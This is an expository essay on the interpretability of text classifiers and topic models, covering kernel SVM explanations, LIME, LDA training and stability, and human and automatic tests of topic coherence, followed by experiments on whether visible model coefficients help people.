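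The near-zero weight of "Nigeria" is a better argument for opacity. The word may have been rare in the training messages, or it may have appeared often but alongside "dollars", "please" and other words that received part of the weight. It may also have been common in legitimate news reports. The weight would be much the same in each case, and the other 1,898 weights wouldn't show which explanation was right. Finding out would require counting words in the training mail or training the filter again without some of them. With a naive Bayes table, the counts behind the entry would be enough. So I would say the audit does show a lack of transparency, because the origin of a particular weight is hard to establish. It also shows that the classifier's reasons are not human ones, which is not a lack of transparency, but Burrell treats the two findings as one.

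### From weights to similarities

So far, every SVM has had one weight per word. The formula for the weights makes it possible to write the same score in another way, known as the *dual form*:

score = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b

With yes-or-no features, xᵢ·x is the number of words that the new message x shares with training message xᵢ. The score therefore compares the new message with the support vectors. Words shared with spam raise the score, words shared with legitimate mail lower it, and some training messages count more than others.

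This suggests explaining a decision by showing the support vectors that mattered most, although the list may not be unique. In the Hotmail example, if C is at least 4, the learner can reach the same weights with α values of 4, 0, 2 and 2 or 2, 2, 0 and 4 (in the order of the table). The two solutions classify every possible message identically, but the first doesn't use the spam with the advertisement and the second doesn't use the legitimate message without one.

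A *kernel* is a function that replaces xᵢ·x with another measure of similarity. The quadratic kernel is (1 + xᵢ·x)². As Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, explain, using it is equivalent to giving the classifier all pairs of features as well as the single ones. For yes-or-no words, multiplying out the square gives

(1 + xᵢ·x)² = 1 + 3 × (words in common) + 2 × (pairs of words in common)

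The filter can now treat "free" differently when it occurs with "party". The program computes the kernel from the number of shared words, so it never has to list the pairs, but a person could list them. The weight of a pair is twice the sum of α over the spam containing both words, minus twice the same sum over the legitimate mail.

Burrell's vocabulary of 1,899 words would produce 1,802,151 pairs. Reading their weights at one per second would take three weeks nonstop. A message that contained 100 of the words would involve 4,950 pairs, too many to check by hand, but a reader could sort them by weight and inspect them from the top. Each weight still has a definite meaning, but the earlier warnings about shared credit and suppressors apply more strongly because pairs overlap heavily with each other and with the single words.

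The Gaussian kernel is different:

K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

If each word is recorded only as present or absent, ‖xᵢ − x‖² is the number of words that one message contains and the other doesn't. If γ is 0.1, two messages that differ in ten words have a similarity of .37, and two that differ in fifty have a similarity of .007. The formula is simple, but it gives "free" no fixed weight. Adding that word to a message multiplies its similarity to every support vector containing "free" by 1.105 and its similarity to every other support vector by .905. Suppose the only two support vectors are a scam and a party invitation, which both contain "free" and have equal α. Adding "free" then raises the score of a message that more closely resembles the scam and lowers the score of one that more closely resembles the invitation.

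For ordinary numerical inputs, a Gaussian kernel implies infinitely many features, so nobody can write out their weights. If the inputs record only whether each word is present, the list is finite because it needs only one feature for every possible combination of words. But with 1,899 words, the number of combinations has 572 digits. Anyone can still inspect the α values and the support vectors, and with patience could calculate a single score from them by hand. But the model no longer has a part that corresponds to a word, so it loses the decomposability that a linear SVM partly keeps.

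Soto-Larrosa and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the kernels use polynomials of limited degree. The SVM's score then has a finite list of coefficients that a program can recover exactly after training. Six variables with polynomials up to degree five give 46,656 coefficients. That is too many to read, so they group the coefficients by number of variables involved and total degree, and report each group's share of the squared weights. In one experiment, classifiers with similar accuracy had very different profiles, some relying mostly on single variables and others on interactions. These profiles are informative for a handful of medical measurements, but for a spam filter, even the simplest such kernel would need a coefficient for every combination of words.

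### Explaining a Gaussian SVM one feature at a time

Researchers have looked for something to replace the missing weights. A nomogram works for a linear SVM, with one line per feature as for naive Bayes. The SVM's score isn't a log-odds, though, so a separately fitted curve is needed to turn it into a probability. A nomogram also works with any kernel that is a sum of separate kernels for each feature, because each line can then show a curved effect. It doesn't work with the Gaussian kernel, which multiplies the features' effects together, so the length of one line would depend on the position along all the others.

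Another approach is to extract rules from the trained SVM. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe several families of these methods. Some build rules from the support vectors alone, while others also use the decision boundary and fit boxes or ellipsoids into each class's region. A box is easy to put into words, for example "spam if it contains 'click' and 'guarantee' but not 'meeting'". But the rules are a second classifier that imitates the SVM, so a reader needs to know how often the two disagree. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call SVMs much more opaque than tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. That may be fair for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, but it is hard to accept for a linear SVM with one weight per word.

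Groenen and Greenacre tried to recover a weight for each original feature. If there are at least as many features as training examples, a linear sum of the features can exactly reproduce a kernel model's outputs on the training data. This is unremarkable, because with that many features some set of weights will usually fit any list of outputs. Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that the kernel's predictions for new data are not a linear sum of the features.

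In their own results, the readable linear approximation lost most of the Gaussian kernel's advantage in accuracy over ordinary logistic regression. They predicted Crohn's disease from 48 groups of gut bacteria in 975 people, using logistic regression with and without a kernel. On new cases, the Gaussian kernel was wrong 16.3% of the time, its linear approximation 20.0% and ordinary logistic regression 20.6%.

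In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) rewrite a Gaussian SVM as a neural network with exactly the same boundary. In a spam filter, the network's first layer would have one unit for each pair of a spam and a legitimate support vector. Each unit computes which of the two the new message is closer to, with an adjustment for their α values. Words in both support vectors have no weight in that unit, and words in only one have a weight of +2 or −2. Two further layers combine the units. Roughly, the message is classified as spam if, for every legitimate support vector, some spam support vector is a better match.

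Rewriting the SVM as a neural network lets researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that passes a network's output back through its layers to the inputs. It produces one number per feature and takes about as much computation as two ordinary classifications. When Bley and colleagues removed features in the order of these numbers, decisions generally flipped sooner than with methods that treat the model as a black box. However, the numbers divide up the network's score, which has the same sign as the SVM's score but not the same size, and they depend on settings the user must choose.

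*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) presents a method for computing exact Shapley values, the averages over orderings on which SHAP is based. A Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature. The method removes a feature by setting its factor to 1, so it doesn't need the model's average output. It handled 1,000 features in about the time that a brute-force calculation took for 20.

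That is mathematically neat, but it doesn't correspond to any real message. A word gets a factor of 1 when the message and the support vector agree about it, so "removing" the word "free" means scoring a message that agrees about "free" both with the support vectors that contain it and with those that don't. The values are exact for this kind of removal, but they may differ from the effect of deleting the word, which is the more natural thing to measure.

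### Posting and Host

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains the classification of a message by deleting words from it. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The user sees perhaps six or ten words with their weights. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it works equally well for an SVM, a neural network or anything else that returns a class or a probability. The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only on that message and close variants of it.

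Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a Gaussian SVM that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The SVM classified 94% of the test posts correctly. For one post, however, the words LIME listed included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters.

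This is the same kind of fault as "bruceg" in Peters's naive Bayes filter, and a simple count would also have exposed "Posting" as suspicious. But LIME shows whether a Gaussian SVM uses the word, which a count can't show.

To measure the damage, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each of the two classes and tested the SVM on them. They also tested a second SVM, trained after they had removed many of the words that wouldn't generalise:

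| Training data | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The usual accuracy test would have selected the wrong classifier. The researchers then showed crowd workers explanations of six posts, each listing six words, and asked them to choose between the two classifiers. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, and they were good at picking the better one. They also did well, though less so, with explanations from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one after another until the decision changes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any reasonable list of words.

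In a further experiment, workers marked words in the explanations that they thought the worse classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. With the best method of selecting posts to show, workers removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these. This suggests that people can repair a model they couldn't simulate, if common sense is enough to recognise its faults.

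It is harder to know whether LIME's lists are accurate. In tests on decision trees and logistic regression models that used at most ten features for any one input, LIME found over 90% of the features the model had used. Researchers can look up which features those models used, but a Gaussian SVM has no such list to compare with LIME's.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes LIME applied to naive Bayes classifiers for newsgroup posts, where a true list of contributions exists. The classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography was right 92% of the time. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every trial. The paper calls these words relevant to the content and says they make the model seem very credible. But "sternlight" seems to be the surname of a frequent contributor to the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet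 provider, so the classifier was probably relying on a person's address.

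## Do the topics found by a topic model mean what their word lists suggest?

Naive Bayes filters and support vector machines learn from documents that somebody has already sorted, so their categories have a meaning before training, as "spam" did for Graham's filter. A topic model starts with an unsorted collection and finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. After training, a person looks at each group and names it, and may misjudge the topic.

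The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), introduced by Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003). Its results are easy to read. Blei and Lafferty fitted a 50-topic model to the journal *Science*, and the ten most probable words of one topic were "infection", "immune", "aids", "infected", "viral", "cells", "vaccine", "antibodies", "hiv" and "parasite". Most people would readily call this topic "infectious disease".

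### How LDA describes a document

LDA treats each document as the result of a random process. Nobody believes that people write this way, but the process gives any collection of documents a definite probability, and the learner looks for topics that make the actual collection as probable as possible. For each document, the process has three steps:

1. Choose the document's topic shares, for example 80% topic 1 and 20% topic 2.
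2. For each word position, pick a topic at random according to those shares.
3. Pick a word at random from that topic's word probabilities.

Here is an invented model with two topics and a vocabulary of five words:

| Word | Probability in topic 1 | Probability in topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| loan | .4 | 0 |
| rate | .3 | 0 |
| bank | .3 | .1 |
| boat | 0 | .4 |
| river | 0 | .5 |

In a document that is 80% topic 1 and 20% topic 2, the probability that any given word is "bank" is .8 × .3 + .2 × .1, or .26. Topic 1 accounts for .24 of this, so an occurrence of "bank" has a 92% chance of coming from topic 1. If the shares are reversed, the chance is .06/.14, or 43%. A word's most likely topic can therefore depend on the rest of the document, whereas naive Bayes gives "bank" the same weight in every document.

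The learner estimates two sets of numbers, the word probabilities of each topic (β) and the topic shares of each document (θ). Together they give the probability of any word in any document:

P(word w in document d) = Σ θ(d, z) × β(z, w)

The sum runs over the topics z. One of Blei and colleagues' experiments used 16,333 newswire articles with 23,075 different words, so a model with 100 topics had about 2.3 million word probabilities, roughly twelve times as many numbers as Graham's second table.

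Blei and colleagues compare LDA with a simpler model in which each document has only one topic. If the topics are given as labels, that simpler model is naive Bayes. LDA needs no labels and lets the topic change from one word to the next, but it still treats a document as a bag of words.

The "Dirichlet" in the name is the probability distribution that supplies the topic shares in step 1. Its shape depends on a constant called α. With two topics and an α of 1, every split between them is equally likely, while a smaller α makes documents that are mostly about one topic more likely.

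The names of topics come from people, not from the model. A reader might call the two topics in the table "finance" and "rivers", but the program calculates only with the columns of numbers, so the name is a post-hoc explanation. Blei and colleagues trained a 100-topic model on 16,000 newswire articles, then named the topics after looking at the top words. In a footnote, they say they use the word "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, but make "no epistemological claims" about the topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions over words.

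They also analysed a new article about grants from the William Randolph Hearst Foundation to four arts institutions in New York. Four topics stood out, and colouring each word by its most probable topic showed how the topics mixed. But the model assigned the words in the foundation's name to several topics, because a bag of words doesn't record that they belong together.

### Learning without labels

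The documents don't come with a topic label for each word, and the best label for one word depends on the labels of all the others. If every word were already labelled, the learner could get each topic's word probabilities and each document's topic shares by counting, as in naive Bayes.

Calculating the exact probability of a document requires accounting for every way of assigning topics to its words. With 100 words and 100 topics, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible assignments. Blei and colleagues conclude that the exact calculation is intractable in general, so every practical LDA program uses an approximation. Their method, variational inference, replaces the true distribution of the hidden topics with a simpler one that ignores most of the dependence between them, then adjusts the simpler distribution to be as close to the true one as possible.

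Gibbs sampling, a popular alternative, is easier to follow. Bíró and Szabó (2009), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation for Automatic Document Categorization*, describe the steps. The program begins with arbitrary topic labels. It then goes through the collection again and again, each time removing one word's label and drawing a new one. The chance of drawing topic z is proportional to

(share of topic z's words that are this word) × (number of other words in this document with topic z + α)

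Suppose "bank" makes up 30% of the words currently in topic 1 and 10% of those in topic 2, and two of the document's other words are assigned to topic 1 and seven to topic 2. With an α of 1 added to each count, the two products are .3 × 3 = .9 and .1 × 8 = .8, so the program picks topic 1 with a probability of .9/1.7, or 53%. (The full formula also smooths the word shares.) Bíró and Szabó repeated the process for 1,000 rounds. A person can check any single step by hand, but the final topics depend on a very long series of random draws.

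The choice of approximation can also affect the result. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) compares two versions of variational inference. The version that could process a full collection of documents reached a better model than the one that could handle only a subset of 100,000 documents.

Even an exact method wouldn't give a unique answer, because the numbering of topics is arbitrary. Swapping topics 1 and 2 in the table, along with their shares in each document, leaves the probability of every document unchanged. A 50-topic model has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent numberings. This is harmless by itself, but "topic 17" in one run need not correspond to "topic 17" in another.

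Because of this symmetry, training LDA is not a convex problem, unlike training a support vector machine. Exchanging topics 1 and 2 in a good solution gives another that fits equally well, but averaging the two solutions makes those topics identical, which usually fits worse. So the fit has at least two separate peaks, and in practice there may be many lower ones between them. Blei and colleagues note that training can get stuck at solutions in which some topics are equal. To avoid this, they initialized each topic with the words of five documents, so the result may depend on which documents they used.

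LDA therefore has only partial algorithmic transparency. We know the learning algorithm's objective and every step it takes, but we can't say that it has found the best topics or that a second run would find the same ones.

### Do repeated runs agree?

Comparing two runs requires a way of matching their topics. Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, use the share of important words that two topics have in common. A word counts as important if it makes up more than one five-hundredth of the words in the topic. They illustrate this with a small example, from which these counts come:

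| Word | Occurrences in topic A | Occurrences in topic B |
|---|---|---|
| trump | 1,668 | 2,860 |
| donald | 259 | 693 |
| president | 91 | 876 |
| women | 397 | 53 |
| debate | 394 | 11 |
| election | 8 | 474 |
| news | 695 | 0 |

Over the full list, ten words are important in at least one topic and five in both, so the similarity is 5/10. A reader would probably label both topics "Trump", but one hardly covers the election, and a researcher who measured coverage of "the Trump topic" over time might get quite different curves from the two. Rieger and colleagues recommend running LDA several times and keeping the run most similar to the others. This makes the result easier to reproduce, but the most typical run may not be the most accurate.

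Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *Repeatability is not recovery*. Nobody knows the true topics of real documents, so they used LDA's own random process to generate 50 artificial collections from ten topics they had chosen. They then ran LDA 50 times on each collection, from different random starts, and compared the runs with one another and with the true topics. They repeated this for several kinds of topic, from clearly separated to overlapping, and for models with 5 to 20 topics.

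The runs generally resembled each other more than they resembled the truth, so an analyst who gets similar topics from repeated runs of LDA may be seeing the same error each time. This result is fairly strong because the artificial documents suited LDA much better than real ones would. They were generated by the process that LDA assumes, and with the α that Magsarjav and colleagues chose (.01), two words from the same document would have the same topic about 92% of the time.

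They summarise the comparisons in an "instability" score. If m is the average similarity over the runs and v its variance, the score is

√[(m − 1)² + v²]

A perfect result scores zero. The name is a little misleading, because the score mostly measures how low the average similarity is, not how much the similarities vary. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most .25 and usually far smaller. For example, if half of the similarities are .6 and half are .8, m is .7 and v is only .01, and the score is .30 with or without v.

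The score tended to indicate the right number of topics, which users of LDA must choose in advance. On the 20 Newsgroups collection of forum posts, the versions that compare top-ten lists gave the highest stability near 20 topics, the number of newsgroups. But the version that compares complete word distributions showed a different pattern, so the number indicated depends on the version used.

The number of topics also affects how much the random start matters. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) compares LDA models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Among the topic counts tested, the seed made the most difference with 5 topics and the least with 200. Newer methods still have this problem. Many of them use a neural network to turn each document into a list of numbers, then group documents whose numbers are similar. *TriTopic*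 (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that different runs of standard programs of this kind often produce groups with an agreement score of only about .72, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers long compared topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents held back from training. To support the claim that topics were meaningful, they printed a few good ones. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) reported the first large experiment to test that claim with people.

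They devised two tasks. In *word intrusion*, a person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of a topic, and the sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another. Among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", nearly everyone will pick "apple". If the five real words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

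*Topic intrusion* tests the shares that the model assigns to a document's topics. A person sees the document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's largest topics, and the fourth, the intruder, is chosen at random from its small ones. The person tries to pick the intruder. The score is the natural logarithm of the intruder's share divided by the share of the topic the person picked. If the intruder has a share of .001 and the person picks a topic with a share of .1, the score is ln(.001/.1), or −4.6. A person who picks the intruder scores zero, the best possible score.

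Chang and colleagues trained three models:

- Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), an older method, fits each training document's topic shares separately.
- LDA assumes that the shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which hardly allows for topics that tend to appear together.
- The correlated topic model (CTM) does allow for them, so documents about genetics can be more likely to discuss disease as well.

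They fitted each model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. They removed proper nouns, because early trials with them had required too much general knowledge, and held back a fifth of the documents to test prediction. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, completed each item in the two tasks.

The CTM usually predicted best. In five of the six comparisons, it ranked the words in the held-back documents higher, by predicted probability, than the other models did. Its lead in the probability it gave those words was small and less consistent. In its best case, Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave the average word about 4% more probability than LDA did.

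But people found the CTM's topics the hardest to understand. LDA did best at word intrusion in most cases, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat the CTM at topic intrusion. Models that predicted better tended to score lower on word intrusion, partly because models with more topics predicted better but had narrower topics, which people found less coherent. On topic intrusion, the number of topics made little difference to LDA's and pLSI's scores, while the CTM's scores fell as its predictions improved.

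The CTM's poor results may be partly due to the test. The model's topics are related by design, so an intruder from one topic may fit quite well with the words of another, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. This would make the intruder harder to spot even if the topics were sensible, but it doesn't explain why word intrusion also got harder as the other models grew.

People easily found the intruder when the LDA topic consisted of "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's five most probable words. A researcher who had named this topic "politics" would have had to overlook "taxis". In the topic-intrusion task, people agreed well with LDA about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance,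 and poorly about the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

Chang and colleagues conclude that people recognise that topics are coherent and can match them to the right documents, and that designers should stop relying on predictive scores to choose between models. Both conclusions seem fair. LDA is trained to maximise the probability of the documents, and a word such as "taxis" can raise that probability without making the topic any easier to name.

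### Automatic scores for coherence

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would predict their results. The most popular, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often two words appear near each other, compared with what chance would produce:

NPMI(v, w) = log [P(v, w) / (P(v) × P(w))] / −log P(v, w)

P(v, w) is the probability that both words occur in the same short stretch of text, usually ten words, in a large reference collection. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and both occur together in 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as they would by chance, and the NPMI is ln 10/ln 1,000, or .33. Words that occur independently get 0 and words that only occur together get 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for the top ten words.

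Early studies found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with human judgements, and researchers soon used it instead of asking people. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically asked people to judge the topics. The evidence that NPMI agrees with human judgements came from older models, whose topics looked rather different.

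Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, training each with 50 topics on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. At least fifteen people judged each topic tested, either by word intrusion or by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale. D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI scores, and LDA came second. People spotted the intruding word more often in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and human judgement never exceeded .48. Of the significant differences in NPMI between sets of topics, 31% to 48% did not appear in the human judgements.

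Some of the largest disagreements show why (the table gives the first few words of each topic):

| Top words | NPMI | Average rating (out of 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | .56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | .30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | .13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, officials | .09 | 2.53 | 100% |

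NPMI gives high scores to obscure words that always occur together, such as the abbreviations in company earnings reports. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for D-VAE. Neural models may also have an unfair advantage, because many of them use word representations that contain much the same co-occurrence statistics as NPMI measures. A model can therefore score well even if a user learns little about the documents from its topics.

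The second row shows a weakness in the human test too. "Taxes" and "bedroom" seem unrelated, and most people failed to find the intruder, but the words are typical of property listings in the *New York Times*, and an editor there would probably recognise the topic immediately. Word intrusion measures whether a list makes sense to people who don't know the collection, so a good topic can fail if its meaning depends on that knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that tests should resemble what users do with topics, and that the people who take them should know the subject.

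### Asking people to use a topic

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a partly overlapping team, follows that suggestion. It starts from how social scientists use topic models. A researcher who wants to know whether donations affect what politicians talk about needs a category such as "healthcare", and needs to know which speeches belong to it. The researcher could plausibly read the same topic as "healthcare" or "medical research", and the choice could change their conclusions.

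In one test, a person reads fifteen top words and seven documents from a topic and writes a label for it. The person then sees seven more documents, one at a time, rates how well each fits the label on a five-point scale, and finally ranks them by how well they represent it. A topic does well if these judgements match how much of each document the model assigned to the topic. This tests whether a reader's label for a topic describes how the model uses it, which is the assumption behind most uses of topic models.

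Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA, which is over twenty years old, with two newer methods: a neural model and BERTopic, a widely used program that groups similar documents. They sampled eight topics from each model for 14,000 Wikipedia articles and eight more for 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress, and recruited at least four people per topic to judge how well documents fit it. On Wikipedia, LDA's topic shares matched people's judgements best and BERTopic's worst. For several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative, so documents the program placed more firmly in the topic tended to fit its label less well.

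People agreed less about which documents fitted an LDA topic when the documents were bills (.31) than when they were Wikipedia articles (.71), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Wikipedia categories built from existing human labels, agreement was .80. The task was evidently clear enough, so low agreement suggests that a topic is too broad or mixes several themes.

NPMI again ranked topics no better than a random order would, with correlations of between −.18 and .01 with the human ranking. The researchers also gave the task to language models, and the better ones agreed with people about individual documents as well as people agreed with each other. Their rankings of whole topics mostly had correlations below .5 with people's, but a single person's ranking did not match the others' any better. For the bills, the correlation between one person and the rest was .09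 on one task and .18 on the other, so there was little agreement among people for a language model to predict.

These were language models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. But Hoyle and colleagues point out a limitation that greater ability would not remove. One of the best signs of a bad topic is that several readers disagree about it, and a program that replaces a single reader can't show this disagreement because it always returns one confident label.

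### What ten words leave out

A list of a topic's top ten words doesn't show their probabilities. The ten words might account for half of the topic's total probability or only a twentieth, and the list could look equally coherent either way. The program also uses the rest of the vocabulary to work out a document's topics, so if the ten words account for only a twentieth, the list omits most of what determines the topic.

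Magsarjav and colleagues found that when the true topics were clearly separated, LDA recovered their top words and the order of those words more accurately than it recovered the complete word probabilities. People read only the top words, so in this case checking the list would give them too favourable an impression of the model.

A topic's word list also doesn't show what is in its documents. The first five words of one LDA topic in the congressional bills were "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card", which suggest credit cards. The people and the language model labelling the topics were also given some of the documents and a longer list of words, and their labels for this topic included "Labor and Employment Legislation" and "Proposed employee protections". Similarly, the words "yard", "season", "team", "yards" and "league" in a BERTopic group suggest American football, but one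 of the group's labels was "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players".

Even a well-named topic can contain documents that don't belong there. The topic shares in a document must add up to 100%, so when a text is about something the model has no topic for, the model must still assign it to the topics it has. Hoyle and colleagues saw LDA assign documents entirely to one topic because no better one was available. In such cases, "100% healthcare" means only that the other topics fit worse, though a reader might reasonably take it as a confident judgement.

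Some listed words may add nothing to a topic's meaning. In Blei and Lafferty's model of *Science*, a topic that begins with "computer" and "methods" also contains "two" and "important", and one about the brain contains "fig", presumably from references to figures. People skip such words when they name a topic, which is sensible if the words are noise, but they might skip "taxis" for the same reason.

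### Classifiers built on topics

Topics can also replace words as the input to a classifier. Blei and colleagues tried this on 8,000 Reuters news stories with a vocabulary of 15,818 words. They trained a 50-topic LDA model without using the stories' categories, described each story by 50 numbers based on its topic shares, and trained a support vector machine on those numbers. This classifier was nearly always at least as accurate as one trained on all the words, for example at recognising stories about grain.

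The fifty weights fit on one page and each belongs to a topic with a plausible name, so they seem much easier to read, but the hard part of the calculation is now producing the topic shares. According to Blei and colleagues, that step takes roughly N²k operations for a document of N words and a model with k topics, or about two million for a 200-word message and 50 topics. That is too many to do by hand, whereas a naive Bayes score for the same message takes at most a few hundred additions.

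A word's effect is also harder to state than in a linear filter based on words. Deleting "free" from a message may change the program's estimate of which topics the other words came from, and all 50 inputs can shift a little. To find the effect, the reader would have to run the program with and without the word.

*Latent dirichlet allocation in web spam filtering* (2008) applies topics to web spam, meaning sites that exist mainly to mislead search engines. The program runs LDA separately on sites that people have marked as spam and on sites they have marked as legitimate. This avoids part of the naming problem, because each topic is already labeled as spam or legitimate. For a new site, the program estimates the shares of all these topics together, adds up the shares of the spam topics and classifies the site as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Combining this method with strong existing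 classifiers improved the F-measure, which balances precision and recall, by 11% in relative terms.

A site's total spam score is fairly easy to interpret because a person decided which sites were spam. A site might score 70% because 45% of it comes from one spam topic and 25% from another, and a reader can look at the top words of both. The reader still has to guess what each topic is about, but the decision doesn't depend on the topics' names.

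However, Bíró and Szabó point out that two classes can produce very similar topics. Honest lenders and loan scams both write about interest rates, so a "loans" topic might appear on both sides. If each of a page's 100 words is equally probable under the two loan topics and impossible under any other, and α is 1, then the number of words assigned to the spam topic is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the program takes one sample of the word labels, as Gibbs sampling does, the page's spam score is effectively a random number between 0 and 100%. The reader might see a high score and a sensible list of loan words, with no sign that another run could have given a low score.

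Bíró and Szabó tried to correct for this by letting similar topics share their weight. They tested the method on 12,000 web pages in eight subject categories, such as health and sports. Their measure was the probability that a page from a category would score higher for that category than a page from outside it:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words | .755 |
| Support vector machine on ordinary LDA topics | .765 |
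| Separate topics for each category | .867 |
| The same, with a carefully chosen vocabulary | .954 |
| The same, with weight shared between similar topics | .958 |

Sharing weight helped only slightly, and far less than choosing a vocabulary of frequent words that were unevenly spread across the categories. As with Graham's rules for capitals and headers, much of the improvement came from a decision people made before training began, and the finished topics don't show that decision.

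The separate topics also outperformed ordinary LDA followed by a support vector machine, the arrangement with the short list of weights. If such a filter gave its largest spam weight to a topic that a reader had named "health", the weight might reflect advertisements for pills, or a hundred less probable words in the topic that the reader never saw. Reading documents with a high share of the topic would help to show which. But retraining the topic model from another random start might leave no "health" topic to check, and the support vector machine would need 50 new weights.

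## Do people who can see a model's parameters understand it better?

Lipton defines simulatability by what a person can do, but researchers usually judge it by a model's form, such as its number of weights. An experiment can test it more directly by comparing people who are shown the weights with people who are not.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing a model's parameters helps people understand it. They argue that researchers can measure interpretability only through its effects on what people do, and that one effect may appear without the others.

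### Apartment prices with and without the coefficients

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only the predictions. Both versions predicted the same rounded price for every test apartment but one, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

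In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw two coefficients were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw eight coefficients did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. The eight-coefficient model is probably simulatable by Lipton's definition, since working out a prediction takes eight multiplications and a few additions, but people estimating a dozen prices in an online survey apparently don't do the arithmetic.

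Understanding the simple model better didn't lead people to use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who could see the simple model's two coefficients strayed from its predictions about as much as people with an eight-feature black box strayed from theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model every time, but they were still more accurate than people who had no model.

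The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it badly overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, even though they could have spotted the cause. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

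Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the oddity of the apartment. People who could simulate the model had also just guessed its inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimate. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. A fourth experiment did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. The harm returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations, but visible coefficients made no significant difference when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

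This fits the distraction theory, but the message also included a request to take the odd combination into account, so it would probably have narrowed the gap whatever its cause. Alternatively, the coefficients may have been persuasive. Someone who reads that a bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept a high price for three of them. If they saw only the price, they would have to judge whether it looked right.

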